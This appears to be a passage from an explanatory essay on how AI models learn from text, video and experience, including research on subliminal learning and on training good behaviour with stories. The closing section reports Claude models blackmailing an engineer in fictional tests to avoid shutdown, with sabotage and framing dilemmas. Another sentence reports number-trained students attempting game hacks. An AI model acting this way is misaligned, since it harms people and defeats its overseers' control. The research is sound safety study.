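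Han and colleagues think two kinds of skill are involved. Reasoning about a picture, such as solving a visual puzzle, depends mostly on the text a model has read, and this reasoning improved in much the same way with all three vision systems they used. Perceiving what is in the picture depends more on the vision system and the image training. When they removed the perception part of the image training, performance fell most on reading text and charts in pictures and on recognising ordinary objects.

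Han and colleagues showed that models also answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone. Scores on such questions therefore overstate how much the models saw. But text-only models also pass a harder test of visual knowledge by writing computer code that draws objects and scenes. Other researchers have used such drawings to train vision systems that then worked on real photographs.

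### Learning from video and action

Some researchers think that text is the wrong place to start. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, often makes the case with a calculation. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

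through the eyes alone. This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child can clear a table, and a language model has no idea how to move a plate. LeCun concludes that machines will have to learn about the physical world mainly from video and other sensory data.

The calculation compares bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas people who write have already picked out what seemed worth saying. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because it lets a machine learn to predict what comes next. A better objection is that blind children receive almost none of this visual data and still learn how plates and tables behave. They learn this by touching and moving things, so their case supports learning from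 experience in general more than learning from video.

LeCun wants machines to build *world models*, which predict how a situation will change, especially after an action. In the design he favours, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a system predicts a summary of the missing part of an image or video rather than every missing pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories should pick up objects and put them down. No text-only model has learned to do this by reading, though V-JEPA 2 is still far from being able to clear a table.

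The same design works on text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a small system trained on text in this way. Its representations matched those of vision models better than the representations of language models 660 times its size did. The result supports LeCun's method but weakens his complaint about text. Some of what language models fail to learn about the visual world may be in the text, and predicting the next word may be an inefficient way to extract it.

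David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers on learning by trial and error, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system trained to imitate what people write will also inherit their mistakes. One trained on the writings of a few centuries ago would have explained the world with the physics of the time, and could have improved on it only by testing its ideas. Silver and Sutton want systems that act, observe what happens and learn from measured results. Such a system would judge a cake recipe, for example, by whether somebody who ate the cake liked it, not by an expert's opinion of the recipe. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and produced 100 million more by trial and error.

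Current models support Silver and Sutton's view of trial and error, but mostly on tasks that use symbols. Developers now usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then let it practise on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check each answer. This has worked very well. The text comes first because an untrained model that tries things at random almost never solves a hard problem. Notes helped the video-game program in much the same way.

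A program can attempt a proof thousands of times overnight, but a robot has to wait for each movement to finish, and its mistakes can be expensive. Many robot builders therefore also begin with told accounts. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) builds on a model trained on text and images, and learns to control movements from recordings of robots.

The contribution of images is difficult to measure. Vision-language models can recover much of how people perceive a surface, including its lightness, grain and shininess, according to *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), but the strongest of them might have learned part of this from text. Finding out would require training two large models that differ only in whether their training data included images. Chlapanis and colleagues could not make that comparison with today's leading models,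 because these were trained on text and images together and have no matching text-only versions.

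## Why does the same text teach different AI models different things?

Two models can learn different things even from exactly the same text, because its effect depends on the state each model was in beforehand. A language model produces its answers using billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training it on a text means changing the weights so that the words of the text become more probable. In its simplest form, each step of training follows one rule:

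θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ, x)

θ (theta) stands for the current weights, θ′ for the new ones and x for the text. L is the *loss*, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words of the text. ∇L, the *gradient*, contains one number for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore lowers the loss. η (eta), the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

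The current weights appear twice on the right-hand side, first as the starting point and again in the gradient, which depends on them. A model calculates a score for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes up the correct word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose two models train on the sentence "The sickener is poisonous", and before training one gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.05. The pushes are proportional to 0.5 and 0.95, so the second model gets nearly twice as large a push.

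Ann and Beth had the same two priors as the models, but Bayes' rule multiplied both women's odds by eight after the forager's story, whereas training makes a larger update to the more surprised model. The training rule also has no term for whether the writer is honest or whether the model has seen the text before. Carol had nothing to learn from hearing the forager a second time, but a model that trains on the same sentence again changes again. Real readers are a little like this too, since they relied more on a story's claims after reading it repeatedly.

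### How one strange sentence spreads

The weights that change during training also affect the model's other answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a strange text about hurricanes that ended with the claim that vermilion is the colour people most often associate with joy. Afterwards the model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

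The researchers had a language model write 1,320 such texts, ranging from plain facts to random words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "ramen". They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training material, then gave it the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme. They measured the spread by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaging the results.

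Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of how much a keyword spread to other sentences was the probability the model gave it in its text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread, and those above it hardly did. Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so the difference came from how surprising the word was in a particular text, not just from how rare it was overall. The pattern was already clear after a model had trained on a text three times.

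Surprise depends on what a model has already learned, so a text that spreads widely in one model may have little effect on another that already predicted it. Surprise predicted the spread in the PaLM 2, Llama and Gemma families, but they did not all learn in the same way. In PaLM 2, the keyword spread more as the model memorised the text, while in Llama and Gemma the spread was not linked to memorisation. Sun and colleagues don't know why surprise predicts the spread.

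The researchers did test whether surprise causes the spread. They took the 48 texts that had spread most and rewrote them to lead up to the keyword through intermediate ideas, which made it less surprising. This reduced the spread by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes reduced the spread in PaLM 2 by 96 per cent and left its memory of the text largely intact. A model can therefore learn a sentence without applying it everywhere, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

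Sun and colleagues compare their main result to human memory, because surprise also helps trigger the storage of new memories in the brain. But a person who remembered the odd claim about joy would probably not start describing sand as vermilion. The rewriting resembles the fuller heart-disease text that helped beginners.

### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

A text can also change a model in ways that nobody could guess by reading it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's favourite animal from lists of numbers, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

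1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and the marks between them.
3. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model that had not been told to love cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

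Student models often picked up the teacher model's preference. One student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, and in 50 per cent afterwards.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model's liking for owls depends on a weight *a*, and its tendency to write the number 87 depends on *a* + *b*. Making the teacher love owls raises *a* by 1, so *a* + *b* also rises by 1 and 87 turns up more often in the lists of numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights then trains on those lists. To match them, it has to raise *a* + *b* by 1, and because the two weights affect 87 equally, training raises each by 0.5. The student's liking for owls rises half as much as the teacher's, although no list mentions an owl. In a different model, the tendency to write 87 might depend on *b* + *c*. That model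 would learn to write 87 just as often, but would like owls no more than before.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives the same explanation for real models: the numbers mean nothing by themselves, but teacher and student share the "same meaningless connections". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

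Real models have far more than three weights, but what the student learns may still be fairly simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in the teacher's internal activity when it was instructed to love an animal. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. The shift also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Adding the shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to an untrained model did not make it favour that animal, and students did not learn those preferences.

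Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. They used small Pythia models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training texts. The control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
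|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of texts | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of texts, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences can therefore pass between different models, but usually only weakly. The contrast was smaller among OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 when they were different. Sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage among these models. Being the same model also stopped helping when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its lists. However, those probabilities reveal more than the lists do, because they include the teacher's probabilities for the names of animals.

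The same numbers can even affect one model differently at different stages of its training. Numbers from a partly trained Pythia model gave later versions of that model a stronger preference than they gave the version that produced them. A student evidently needs both the right starting weights and enough training to respond to the numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked to a meaningful extent in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the method worked when they trained a small add-on to the model but failed when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later got it to work while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. The preference can also depend heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The student that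 mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers did so in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt they had used in training.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In an experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers attempted a hack in 58 per cent of game episodes, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and at most 7 per cent for students of ordinary teachers. Checking a text for harmful content would not reveal such an effect.

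Nothing closely similar happens with human listeners. The Indian readers of the wedding letter also learned more because they shared the writer's background, but they learned from what the words meant to them. The number lists have no meaning related to wolves for any reader, and no two people start life with identical brains.

### Reading a text and training on it

A model can also use a text without training on it. A user can put the text in the *prompt*, which is all the input the model receives when it answers. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so once the text is removed from the prompt, the model retains nothing from it.

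*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares training Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on invented facts with putting the facts in its prompt. In both cases, the researchers tested what the model could infer. For example, one text says that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the right name from four.

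| Inference | Facts in the prompt | Training on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| From a description back to a celebrity's name | Nearly always right | Almost never right |
| From "femp are more dangerous than glon" to "glon are less dangerous than femp" | Better than training | Worse than the prompt |
| From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" to "all troff are yomp" | Much better than training | Somewhat better than guessing |
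| Reversing a fact that belongs to a large body of related facts | Better than training | Better than guessing |
| Working out what a kind of thing is like, given only the wider category it belongs to | Hardly better than training | Poor |

The trained model did worse than guessing on the celebrities because it always chose names that had followed descriptions elsewhere in its training. The training rule helps explain why the model could not reverse the facts. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the film's title more probable after her name, but the rule doesn't require her name to become more probable after the title. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can use all of it to work out the answer.

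Related facts made reversal easier, probably because they gave the model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may more easily produce "eagles are a type of bird" if it has also learned that eagles have wings. People's concept networks seem to help them in a similar way. The last row of the table covers the kind of inference blind adults make when they work out that an ostrich has feathers because it is a bird. The model did badly on this either way, but the researchers had replaced all the familiar words with invented ones, so the model could not use anything it already knew about birds.

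Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They put the training texts in a model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training material. In many cases, training on the expanded material worked better than putting the original texts in the prompt. So the original texts contained enough information, but training on them alone had not taught the model to use it flexibly.

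Longer prompts made the model perform worse, so the researchers included only about an eighth of the texts from the largest collections. But Sun and colleagues found that surprising keywords were much less likely to spread from a prompt than from training.

A person who understands a story usually remembers some of it, but a model can reason well about a story in its prompt and retain none of it afterward. A model can also train on a story and still be unable to reason from it, like the pupil who could repeat the sentences about heart valves but could not infer what a leaky valve would do.

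### Teaching good behaviour with stories

If a model can learn to repeat a text without learning to use it, then a model trained on descriptions of good behaviour might recite them and still behave badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reason to study this because some of its models had blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Teaching Claude Why* that the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way AIs behave in science fiction. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

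The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on various texts and tested it on three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI doing the right thing in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About as much text, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
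| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of the right action helped much less than examples that included the reasons for it. Training on advice was also far more efficient, although in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

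Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results enough to make the problem look nearly solved, but it did not improve the results of a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the lowest rate of misbehaviour on that audit.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the models, like human readers, carried something over from fiction into other situations. The stories narrated the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, but the researchers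 don't know whether this psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

Models also learned facts less well when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn most of their facts from documents. Training on answers might instead teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about the subject. A human listener also learns about both the speaker and the subject, but she can usually tell the two apart.

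The models gave different answers when asked "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so part of what they had learned was about a character called Claude rather than themselves. Still, models that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

Lindsey, who works at the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, in which some training carried over and some did not. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older models and a limited set of tests, and they say they don't fully understand why the documents work. Developers therefore can't assume that a story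 that improved one model's behaviour will do the same for the next model, or for the same model in an unfamiliar situation.
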